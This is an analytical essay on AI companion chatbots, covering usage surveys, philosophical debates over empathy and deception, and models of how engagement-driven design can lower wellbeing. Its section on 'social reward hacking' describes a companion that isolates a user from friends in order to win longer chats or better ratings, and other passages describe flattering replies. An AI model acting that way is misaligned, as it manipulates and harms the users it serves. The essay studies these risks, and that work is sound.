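# AI companionship, engagement metrics and the question of harm to society

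## AI companions: what they are, who uses them and what is in dispute

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. The user types or speaks, and a language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation plausibly) answers as a friend, a partner or a fictional character would. Many more people use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for the same purposes. Supporters see these chatbots as a source of comfort for people who have too little of it. Critics object that the chatbots feel nothing, and that companies which profit from attention will leave their users more dependent rather than better off.

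### The products

Replika, one of the older companion apps, gives each user a single companion with a name, a face and a memory of earlier conversations. On Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, users choose among a great many characters, often created by other users, or write their own. Michael Robb, presenting research by Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children and technology, calls Character.AI the most popular companion platform among teenagers and describes its characters as fictional personas, celebrities and anime figures. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after lawsuits alleged links between the platform and teenage suicides.

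People have confided in chatbots for as long as chatbots have existed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. The program picked keywords out of a typed sentence and turned the sentence into a question. If a user complained about their mother, it might ask to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum's secretary knew what it was, but still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. For decades afterwards, most chatbots ran on hand-written rules. Microsoft's XiaoIce, which launched in China in 2014, added machine learning and was designed for long conversations. Replika followed in 2017. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of the company that made it, had earlier built a bot from a dead friend's text messages. Large language models then replaced most of the scripting. Character.AI opened to the public in 2022, about two months before ChatGPT.

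The line between a companion and a general-purpose chatbot is loose, because users can turn a general-purpose chatbot into a companion. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, covers Americans who use systems like ChatGPT and Gemini for social or personal purposes. Of these, 19% had given their chatbot a name, 16% had customised its personality and 28% had told it how to treat them. Even so, a finding about a companion app such as Replika may not hold for ChatGPT, because companion apps sell the bond itself, while ChatGPT earns its money from many kinds of work.

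### How many people use chatbots this way

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults whose make-up mirrored the census. Over the previous year, a third of them (33%) had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% had used a product designed for companionship, while 68% had used general-purpose AI. Both figures presumably describe the third who had used AI for these purposes, since 68% is larger than the share of the whole sample who had done so. If so, fewer than 2% of UK adults had used a dedicated companion. Everyone in the sample had signed up for a trial of conversations with a chatbot (the conversations raised attachment without improving wellbeing), so they may be keener on AI than other UK adults.

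*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. Only 4% used them for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that young adults used chatbots for emotional support at double the national rate.

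Three months later, the Elon survey found a much higher figure, 27% of adult internet users. But it counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Of this group, 32% had discussed their feelings or things on their mind, 20% had sought company when lonely and 9% had used a chatbot for romantic chat. Those shares are roughly 9%, 5% and 2% of all adult internet users, and the first two are very close to Pew's figures. The products used were also similar to those in the British data, with 83% of the group having used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI.

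Estimates for teenagers are further apart. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, found that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. But the most quoted figure, 72%, comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, a survey of 1,060 teenagers (MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says* gives the survey dates). Common Sense Media's newer study, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), included children as young as nine and found that 37% of the children who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Two reports from autumn 2026 describe larger surveys. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers a survey of 5,500 US schoolchildren by the JED Foundation, a mental health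 charity, and *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) covers a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people in 16 countries.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults; published 2025 | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support, past year | 33% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults; February 2026 | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
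| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users; May 2026 | Any of seven uses, including amusement, past six months | 27% |
| Common Sense Media | US, ages 13–17; April–May 2025 | Any use of an "AI companion" | 72% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, ages 13–17; September–October 2025 | Emotional support or advice, ever | 12% |
| Common Sense Media | US AI users, ages 9–17; March 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems, ever | 37% |
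| JED Foundation, via NPR | US, ages 9–17, in schools; reported October 2026 | Schoolwork plus either companionship or use when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two-thirds |
| Gallup, via Gault | Ages 15–22, 16 countries; reported November 2026 | Use of AI as a companion | 33% |

Most of the spread comes from how broadly each question defined use. The survey behind the 72% figure defined "AI companions" for teenagers by what they can be used for, and Robb lists the examples: chatting about your day, talking through feelings, designing a character and role-playing with figures from a favourite show. Teenagers who had tried a companion only once were counted. Only about one in three of the teenagers had used one for social interaction and relationships, a category that included role-play and conversation practice. The JED figure is similarly broad. A 15-year-old in Texas told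 NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would be all right because he was scared of failing a chemistry test. He seems to fit JED's category as well as someone who spends every evening with an AI girlfriend.

How often people discuss their feelings with AI also matters. In the 2026 Common Sense Media study, 37% of children did so, but 14% of all the children did so less than once a month and only 5% did so daily. Asked whom they would turn to first with a personal problem, 56% of all the children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Results also depend on how the question is asked. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center gave people a list of activities, 32% selected discussing their feelings or things on their mind, but 50% of the same people agreed with the statement that they use AI to "talk through personal problems or feelings".

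Use has probably also risen over time. PsyPost's *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* reports that one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21 told RAND, a US research institute, in early 2025 that they had sought mental health advice from AI when sad, angry or nervous. By June 2026 the share was almost one in five in a new survey, according to Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). Differences in wording cannot explain all the variation between surveys, because Pew's 4% for companionship and Gallup's 33% came from fairly similar questions. Gallup's respondents were much younger and mostly lived outside the United States, but nobody has shown that age and country account for the whole gap. For American adults, one in ten looks like a reliable estimate of use for emotional support, since two surveys with different designs produced figures close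 to it. For teenagers, estimates range from about one in eight to one in three, with daily use below 10%.

People who seek companionship or support from AI are disproportionately young and already use AI a lot. Heavy users in the British sample were eleven times as likely as others to have sought it. Loneliness is also associated with this use. In the 2026 Common Sense Media study, 45% of child AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 31% of other child users. The Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health surveyed Americans aged 13 to 24 and found that 12% had used generative AI for their mental health, mostly with tools not designed for the purpose. Of those who had, 65% said they did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. These surveys do not establish whether loneliness leads people to use chatbots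 or results from using them.

### Measures of use and measures of effect

Companies use engagement metrics to measure how much people use their products. Session length is the time, or the number of messages, between opening a conversation and leaving it. Daily active users is the number of different people who open the product on a given day. Retention is the share of new users still active a set number of days after their first use. For example, if 1,000 people install an app on 1 March and 150 of them open it on 31 March, its 30-day retention is 15%. Total user counts are a poorer guide to how much people use a product. Kirk and colleagues put the combined users of services such as Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI in the hundreds of millions, but a running total can include everyone who tried an app once and deleted it. No engagement metric can show whether a person returns because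 yesterday's conversation helped or because stopping is hard.

Researchers need other instruments to measure how the conversations affect people. The most common is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a set of 20 questions about how often a person has feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, so totals range from 20 to 80, with higher totals indicating greater loneliness. Many studies use a three-question version. Measures of social connectedness assess either how close people feel to others or how often they see and can rely on friends and family. Results on the two kinds of scale can diverge, since someone with a chatbot might feel less lonely while seeing fewer people.

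Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional needs to the point that its absence causes distress or cutting back is hard. There is no agreed test for it. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress, the sadness a user felt each week when the conversations ended, and reliance, which included wanting to bring problems to the chatbot between sessions. Common Sense Media asked children how hard a month without AI would be, and 42% of daily users expected it to be hard. This is a weak measure of emotional dependence, because a child who relies on AI for homework would give the same answer. The Imagining the Digital Future Center came closer by asking how people would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. In that survey, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all.

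### Three claims that critics often run together

One charge against AI companions is that the conversations are emotionally hollow, because the chatbot produces the signs of care but no one behind them feels or risks anything. This is largely a philosophical question, and measuring users' loneliness won't settle it. Another charge is that companions harm their users. Testing it means comparing users' mood, sleep, friendships and safety with what they would have been otherwise. The charge that companions harm society also covers effects on people who have never used one.

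Disputes about AI companions involve three separate questions: whether the software feels anything for the user, whether the user is harmed, and whether society is harmed. A nurse might talk to a companion app after every night shift, sleep better for it and see her friends as often as before, even though the app feels nothing. That exchange would be hollow, but it would harm no one. If the app did feel something for her, she could still make herself ill by staying up with it until noon, though one nurse's illness would hardly be a social problem. And if millions of people were well and content with companions that felt something for them, but stopped calling elderly relatives and going to the local choir, the relatives and the choir would suffer even though the users did not.

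Many users seem to draw these distinctions themselves. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, about three-quarters of respondents said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI, yet a majority expect AI to make society more isolated and lonely. Only 36% agreed that AI cares about their wellbeing. One respondent, who saw the relationship as somewhat like friendship, wrote that AI does not care about its users, though "it is good at making me feel like it does".

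## Does it matter that the chatbot feels nothing?

The survey respondent just quoted accepted the critics' main premise, that the chatbot feels nothing, and still saw something like friendship in the relationship. Critics think this person is missing something, but they disagree about what. Some hold that an exchange without feeling is worth less to the user than it appears, even if it makes them happier. Others predict damage that should eventually show up in people's friendships and habits, and evidence could prove those predictions wrong.

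Nearly everyone in this dispute assumes that chatbots feel nothing. One exception is the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in May 2026 described telling the chatbot Claude that it was conscious even if it did not know it. Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, calls this a delusion. If Dawkins were right, only some of the arguments against AI companions would fail.

### Pretend empathy and feeling heard

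Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, has studied people's attachments to machines since the Tamagotchi, a toy that its owner has to feed. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, she defines empathy as putting yourself in someone's place, caring, and committing to stay the course. A chatbot predicts suitable next words, but it has no stake in the conversation, takes no risk and has no life in which the user plays a part. It can therefore only perform empathy, which Turkle calls "pretend empathy". The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn similarly writes in The Conversation that someone who empathises must feel what it is like to have the other person's emotions. The AI Now Institute quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, also says that a helper must share in the other person's experience of a problem.

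The conclusion follows almost immediately from any of these definitions, so it can settle what to call the chatbot's replies but not whether the feeling they lack is what helps people. A baby may fall asleep to a recorded lullaby even though the recording feels no love.

Turkle also predicts that people who get used to conversation without friction will lose the ability to put themselves in another's place and negotiate differences. She told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that people start to judge other humans by what a chatbot can deliver. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts that people will stop giving one another empathy and stop seeking it, since asking is often an imposition and often brings unwelcome advice. These predicted harms are measurable, and they don't depend on whether the chatbot feels anything. A chatbot that felt for its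 user, but was just as patient and available at all hours, could leave that user just as dissatisfied with human company.

The main reply is that people may benefit from feeling heard, whatever the source. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) considers what AI's expressions of empathy do for the recipient and sets aside whether AI can empathise. It cites research in which people who confided in a chatbot felt as good afterwards as people who confided in a person. It also cites evidence that people tell virtual agents more because they worry less about being judged, which would make the absence of a human listener part of the appeal.

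*In praise of empathic AI* also argues that human empathy is limited. People avoid empathising with strangers, tire of it, favour their own group and sometimes treat others unfairly for the sake of the person they feel for. Inzlicht and colleagues found none of these failings when they gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic empathy experiments, but a few researchers trying out prompts is weak evidence. The shortage of human attention is better documented. In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (2025), Paul Bloom, a psychologist who also co-wrote *In praise of empathic AI*, describes people who have outlived their friends or whose families are distant, and points out that there is not enough money or manpower to give every lonely person a sympathetic ear day after day. For a housebound widower, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no company at all.

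Turkle thinks people who make this comparison give up too early. She told Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*, that there are too few carers because governments have cut the programmes that paid for them, and that the technology industry makes loneliness worse and then sells the cure. She may well be right about the funding, but her argument is about what a society should pay for, and it doesn't show that the widower would be better off tonight without the chatbot.

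### Comfort that depends on a false belief

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the most careful version of the deception argument more than twenty years ago, about a robot dog. Sony advertised its AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", and some researchers hoped that such robots would comfort lonely old people. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, calls the plan unethical. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

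1. A robot pet feels nothing, so it cannot return its owner's affection.
2. The owner can get the most important benefits of a pet only by believing, at some level, that the robot does return it.
3. People have a duty to themselves, though a weak one, to see the world accurately. They should at least avoid delusions that lead them to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.
4. An owner who takes comfort this way therefore fails in that duty, and a company that intends or can foresee the delusion does wrong.

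Sparrow concedes that an imitation animal might produce all the same feelings as a real one. He objects that love and grief are good for people only when they have a fitting object. He asks readers to imagine hooking their grandparents up to a virtual reality machine that convinces them they are going to parties and skiing, while they lie in a drab room in a nursing home. He thinks few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents were willing. His argument is about lost value, so it could be sound even if every owner were healthier and happier. It also depends on the robot being a simulation, and Sparrow says his arguments would no longer apply if someone built a robot with a real personality.

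The argument seems to apply more strongly to chatbots than to AIBO, which communicated through barks, tail-wags and musical tones. Turkle calls the use of the first person "the original sin of chatbots", since a program that writes "I" implies that the word refers to someone. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that deception by robots can also be harmful, because an illusion of sentience can lead people to trust a robot too much and to use it for the care and companionship of vulnerable people.

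Many users reply that nobody has deceived them. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with AI. Members of that community swap prompts and compare persona settings, so they can hardly believe that their partners are human. Sparrow anticipated this reply. He concludes that people who say they love a robot as they would love a pet, but also say they know it is a robot, must hold the mistaken belief subconsciously. This protects his second premise, but only by ruling out anything a user could say as evidence against it.

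*Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (Rodogno, 2016) offers another explanation of the same feelings. Readers cry over the death of Anna Karenina without believing, at any level, that a woman has died. Rodogno draws on attempts by philosophers of art to explain how this is possible, and argues that affection for a robot pet need not involve sentimentality. Inzlicht and colleagues similarly compare chatbots to television characters.

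The comparison with fiction is good but limited. A novelist is a person who meant something by the book, and the book does not address its reader by name or claim to have missed her. Readers also don't worry that the publisher will rewrite the hero overnight, whereas one woman whom Pang and colleagues interviewed had feared losing her AI partner because of the platform's rules. Prayer is closer in some respects, because the person praying speaks to someone, hopes for care and usually hears no ordinary answer. Believers, however, think that someone is listening, and if they are right, prayer is not hollow. If they are wrong, their comfort rests on a false belief, and Sparrow's duty would seem to count against prayer as well as robot dogs. Giving up that comfort is a lot to ask of a grieving person, which suggests that the duty is either very weak or has exceptions. Fiction remains the better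 comparison for users who are certain that no one is there.

More than a third of users in the Elon University survey held the false belief, so it is not rare. The belief may also be part of why chatbots help people. Bloom describes a trial in which people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot called Therabot for several weeks. Many came to believe that it cared about them, and their symptoms improved compared with those of people who received no treatment. The trial does not show that the belief caused the improvement, but defenders of companions cannot assume that it played no part. Inzlicht and colleagues call it dishonest and manipulative to offer empathic AI without telling people what it is. They also noticed that ChatGPT's comforting replies to them included a statement that it could not share feelings as humans do, and they wonder how much such disclaimers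 matter. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted to talk to it in private.

### Cost and reciprocity

Another objection is that a chatbot's replies cannot show people that they matter. Someone who listens to a friend's troubles gives up time and takes on some of the distress. Because attention is scarce, choosing to give it shows the friend that they matter. A chatbot gives up nothing by replying and would answer anyone in the same way. Inzlicht (2024), in *The Anti-Anti Approach*, credits the neuroscientist Anat Perry with the critique that *In praise of empathic AI* set out to answer.

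*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) makes the more practical argument that genuine empathy leads people to expect closeness and future commitment, and that it loses some of this function when it becomes easy to produce or automated. If a friend sits with you in a hospital waiting room at two in the morning, part of the comfort is learning that she would probably come again. A chatbot can be just as attentive, but its attention is no evidence that anyone will drive you home. On this view, people lose information about whom they can count on, which could become a measurable harm if they relied on support that was never going to turn into help.

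Yet effort can't be all that makes care valuable, since some people find listening easy and we don't think less of their kindness. Many users are also drawn to AI because responding takes it no effort. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong describes texting an AI at 2 a.m. and getting a long reply from something "always patient". Inzlicht and colleagues accept that recipients may feel most cared for when someone has made an effort for them in particular, and treat this as an open empirical question.

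According to the argument from reciprocity, friends care about each other, and what happens to one affects the other. A chatbot has nothing at stake, so a relationship with it cannot be a friendship. Sparrow adds two points about pets that also apply to chatbots. A person can share an experience only with a companion that has experiences. And a real animal has needs, so its owner can be kind to it or neglect it. Someone devoted to a machine misses the chance to look after anyone and to be loved. In a talk that the Harvard Gazette (2023) reported, Turkle said that life online had already given people "the pleasures of companionship without the demands of friendship".

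Pang and colleagues mention one answer from other researchers, that a "functional" reciprocity does exist, since what the user types shapes what the AI writes and the AI's replies shape the user in turn. This answer is weak, because a thermostat and a householder also adjust to each other. A better answer is that people value many things besides friendship, such as a diary or a familiar voice on the radio, and that someone who wants ten minutes of sympathy after a bad shift may not be looking for a friend. I think the argument shows that a chatbot cannot replace a friend. Whether anyone is worse off for having one as well depends on displacement, the time and effort that users give the chatbot instead of other people, which we can't measure through philosophy.

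### Loneliness as a warning

Bloom's objection would apply even if chatbots had feelings. Drawing on the neuroscientist John Cacioppo, he treats loneliness as a biological signal like hunger or pain. The discomfort prompts people to text a friend or turn up for brunch, and to ask what they have been doing to drive others away. A companion that relieves the discomfort without ending the isolation removes the reason to change, and a flattering one also removes the criticism. Bloom imagines a teenager who never learns to notice when others are bored, because his companion always acts captivated by his monologues. He concludes that many people, especially the young, could become worse at relationships.

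Bloom predicts a measurable harm, but his prediction is hard to test. The better a companion relieves loneliness, the more he worries, so a trial in which users feel less lonely cannot refute him. Researchers would have to examine the users' friendships some time later.

Bloom makes an exception for people who cannot act on their loneliness, particularly the elderly and the cognitively impaired. He thinks their loneliness is needless suffering and that offering them comfort is humane. The line is harder to draw than his examples suggest. In the JED Foundation and Surgo Health survey, most of the young Americans who turned to AI for their mental health said they had no one else to confide in. They belong to the age group that Bloom most wants to protect from companions, but at least some of them may be as unable to act on their loneliness as a housebound 85-year-old.

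### What people say when they rate the replies

Psychologists have tested part of this dispute by asking people to rate supportive messages. In an early study, which Bloom describes, health professionals compared doctors' answers to nearly 200 questions on a Reddit forum with ChatGPT's answers, without knowing who had written each one. They rated ChatGPT's answers empathic or very empathic about ten times as often as the doctors'. These raters hadn't asked the questions themselves, but *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies asked the recipients of the messages and again found higher ratings for AI. AI's ratings stayed higher even when people were paid to write better replies.

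*A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* pools these studies to support a longer review. Shi and colleagues estimate the advantage of short AI replies at a Cohen's d of 0.55. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.55 means that a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65 times in 100. This is a solid advantage, but the task is narrow. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) notes that the claims that AI is better at empathy come from replies to short emotional passages, which are very different from months of companionship.

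Labelling a reply as AI-written, by contrast, lowers its ratings. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI can help people feel heard but that an AI label weakens the effect. Shi and colleagues cite this study and Rubin and colleagues (2025) as evidence that people find a reply less empathetic when they think a machine wrote it. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), the review by Ong and colleagues that the meta-analysis supports, calls these "two dueling effects" and describes a paradox in which people still prefer human empathy even though they sometimes rate AI's more highly. Inzlicht and Perry, who began on opposite sides, both worked on the review.

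Knowing that empathy comes from an AI does not always make people rate it below a human's. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between human and AI empathy and gave them what they chose. Participants tended to choose the human, but they rated AI empathy higher even though they knew the source. When Shi and colleagues assigned partners at random, however, AI did better than humans only among people who had wanted AI.

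Neither result settles whether it is bad that the chatbot feels nothing. High ratings in a blind test show that the text is good, which the critics never denied. Turkle herself found ChatGPT's voice "just too good" when she demonstrated it at a college reunion. Participants in a blind test also don't know whether a person or a machine wrote the text, which is the one fact the critics think matters. The drop in ratings after labelling shows that people care who wrote the words, but their reasons could be good or bad. Some participants may have expected machines to be cold, and Inzlicht and colleagues point to evidence that people grow more open to AI after good experiences with it. If that drop disappeared in ten years, Turkle could say that people had learned to settle for less, while her opponents could say that people had got over a prejudice.

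The experiments give some reason to doubt Sparrow's second premise, that the main benefits require a false belief. If the benefits of brief comfort depended on one, telling people that a machine wrote the message should remove most of its value, but in Wenger's study it did not. However, Sparrow was writing about love and companionship, and reading a few kind sentences from an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor test of either.

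## Why a product built for engagement can lower wellbeing

Experiments with brief replies also omit the financial incentive of the company behind a commercial companion, which usually earns more when people use the product more. Critics argue that this incentive makes such products worse for users over time, even if nobody at the company wants that.

### From revenue to product design

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that companion apps typically make their money from engagement. How closely revenue follows use depends on the business model. An app that shows adverts can earn more from each extra minute of use, and loses that income when users leave. An app that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing from an extra message and has to pay for the computing power to answer it, so it mainly needs users to renew.

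Use is also much easier to measure than wellbeing. A company's servers already record every message, but to find out whether its users' lives were going better, the company would have to question them repeatedly over months and separate the chatbot's effect from that of a new job or a break-up. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at Google, says that diary studies and long-running surveys are hard to scale up and that their results rarely influence how developers train a model. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose a measure called "return on flourishing", which compares the wellbeing a product adds with its costs and risks. Nobody has validated the measure yet, and Ruan and colleagues don't think it is ready to use as a training target.

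Companies test product changes by giving two versions to random groups of users and keeping the one that scores better on a chosen metric, a method called A/B testing. If the metric is how much people use the product, then after hundreds of tests the product is made up of features that kept people using it. These might include a good memory, or a hint that the character gets sad when left alone. This can happen without anyone at the company intending harm or knowing why one version scored better.

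This shows only that companies don't select their products for wellbeing. Hairdressers also depend on repeat customers, and haircuts are not getting worse. For wellbeing to fall, some of what keeps people using a companion must be bad for them.

### An invented example

Suppose a company tests two styles of reply (the numbers here are made up). With style A, the chance that a user goes on to another turn is always 0.90, so conversations average 1/(1 − 0.90) = 10 turns. With style B the chance is 0.96, so they average 25 turns. The value of a turn is how much better or worse it is than what the user would otherwise have done, such as sleeping or ringing a friend.

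| Reply style | Chance of another turn | Average turns | Value per turn | Total for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 10 | +0.2 | +2 |
| B | 0.96 | 25 | −0.05 | −1.25 |
| B, with better replies | 0.96 | 25 | +0.1 | +2.5 |

The company can see how many turns each style produces but not what they are worth to users, so it picks B in either case. That choice leaves users worse off if B's turns are worth −0.05 each, but it is the better one if they are worth +0.1. B is better overall whenever its turns are worth more than +0.08 each, which is less than half the value of a turn with A, so long conversations are not a bad sign in themselves.

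### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Someone may stay for 25 turns that leave them worse off because they find it hard to stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with potato chips at a party. A guest who has emptied the bowl may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. A host who judges only by the empty bowl will refill it in either case, just as a product built for engagement will encourage more use whether or not it benefits the user.

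Their model is about feeds of posts or videos, and it splits the user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item it has just seen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If not, the reflective self decides. The reflective self looks ahead, and it also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four quantities matter:

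- *v* is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants to continue.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self may carry on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, and each of these costs the user *W*, because the time could have gone elsewhere. Adding the phases gives:

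Average length of a visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Average net gain = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net gain would be negative, the reflective self stays away altogether.

If *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, a user looks at two items on average and gains 4 when there is no moreishness (*p* = 0). When *p* is 0.5, the average visit lasts three items and the gain falls to 3. When *p* is 0.8, it lasts six items and the gain is zero. Above 0.8, the user quits. A company that raised *p* in small steps would see visits triple in length and then stop without warning, and Kleinberg and colleagues think this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. But visits also get longer when *q* rises, which makes the user better off, so the company can't tell from the length of visits whether *p* or *q* has risen.

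Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the best content for the user in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. They also prove that if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, a company that maximises engagement will come close to maximising welfare. Moreishness and value can also rise together. For example, a companion that remembers the name of a user's sister is probably both harder to leave and more worth talking to. In such cases, engagement and welfare can both rise for a while and then diverge.

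In an extension of the model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that having to choose the next item interrupts the impulsive self. Having to write the next message to a chatbot is more of an interruption than a feed video that starts by itself, which should help users. A reply that ends with a personal question may cancel some of that advantage.

Kleinberg and colleagues give companies the benefit of the doubt by assuming that the platform wants only to make its users happy. They also assume that the reflective self correctly predicts how a visit will go. If so, style B could never win while its turns were worth −0.05, because users would foresee the loss and stay away. It can win only while people misjudge it or find it hard to act on what they know.

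People's judgments on reflection are also a debatable measure of their welfare. A man may regret his evenings with an AI companion because his colleagues would laugh at him, even though the evenings do him good.

### Liking and wanting

Kleinberg and colleagues treat moreishness as a fixed property of the content and leave out habit. Research on addiction suggests that the pull can grow with use. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review their 1993 theory, which separates liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again.

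Rats that had lost nearly all of the brain chemical dopamine in their brains' reward areas never sought food or anything else, but still reacted to a sweet taste as rats do when they like it. This was evidence against neuroscientists' earlier view that dopamine produced pleasure. People can also seek something without liking it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless but kept pressing the cocaine button more often.

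According to the theory, repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system more sensitive in vulnerable people, and the change can last for years. Wanting can then outgrow liking even if liking doesn't fall. A ten-year study of drinkers found that those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

Robinson and Berridge devised the theory for drugs, and even there it describes only a minority of users, since 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. They now think it also fits some people with behavioural addictions such as compulsive gambling. Most companion users are probably nothing like these people. Milder forms may be more common. Kirk and colleagues designed their four-week trial to measure liking and wanting separately. They also note that excitement fades in good human relationships while attachment deepens.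 Continuing to want a companion after the excitement fades is therefore worrying only if the person gets little in return.

### Ratings of single conversations

Companies can also ask people which replies they prefer, which should catch some of what engagement metrics miss. Someone who meant to be asleep by eleven may give a poor rating to a conversation that ended at two. In the standard method, people compare replies, and developers train a reward model to predict which ones people will prefer, then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. But each judgement covers only one reply or one conversation. Denton and colleagues use the term "alignment myopia" for the assumption that what people prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time.

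A man might ask his AI companion every night for three months whether his girlfriend is angry with him, and never ask her. The companion reassures him each time, and he gives it full marks because he feels better. His ratings are honest, but they can't capture the harm, because each one covers a single night and the harm comes from the repetition.

Novelty causes another error. Kirk and colleagues found that short-term preferences, the kind developers typically use in training, overestimate how much people will later approve of a chatbot that claims feelings and invites a bond. Safety training does not remove the problem. *Position* (2026) argues that a model can be safe and aware of mental health and still be optimised for short-term engagement.

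Denton and colleagues review existing studies and do not compare chatbots trained in different ways. They give good reasons to distrust short-term ratings but can't show how much harm the ratings do. They also admit that their proposal could become paternalistic, because a company that overrules what its users like has to decide what is good for them, and ideas of a good life differ between people and cultures.

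### When the chatbot changes what the user wants

All these methods assume that the user's preferences exist before the conversation starts. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a long relationship with a chatbot changes what people want and how they judge what they get. The paper uses "socioaffective alignment" to mean making an AI system serve its user's goals while taking account of how the user and the system influence each other.

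Kirk and colleagues describe a failure they call "social reward hacking". In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. A companion might use social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings while harming the user's long-term wellbeing. For example, it might make a user feel that her friends don't understand her, and then comfort her when she stops seeing them. They think such behaviour may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people find it easier to guard against an obvious manipulator.

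Users of AI companions may face three conflicts. Comfort now may get in the way of what they need later. Advice from a companion they trust may help them decide, or may leave them with choices that are not really their own. And a companion that works well may compete with the people in their lives. Designers could respond to the first conflict by adding some friction, so that users keep practising skills they would otherwise lose.

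This makes the two-selves model harder to apply, because the model relies on the reflective self's judgment. After a year with a companion, a user may sincerely approve of evenings she would once have called a waste, so under the model she has lost nothing. Human friends change us too, and nobody objects when a friend gets us into climbing. Kirk and colleagues accept that it is hard to distinguish legitimate changes in preference from undue influence. One relevant difference is that a companion, unlike a friend, can be put through hundreds of A/B tests to find the version users spend the most time with.

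### Hypotheses about harmful traits

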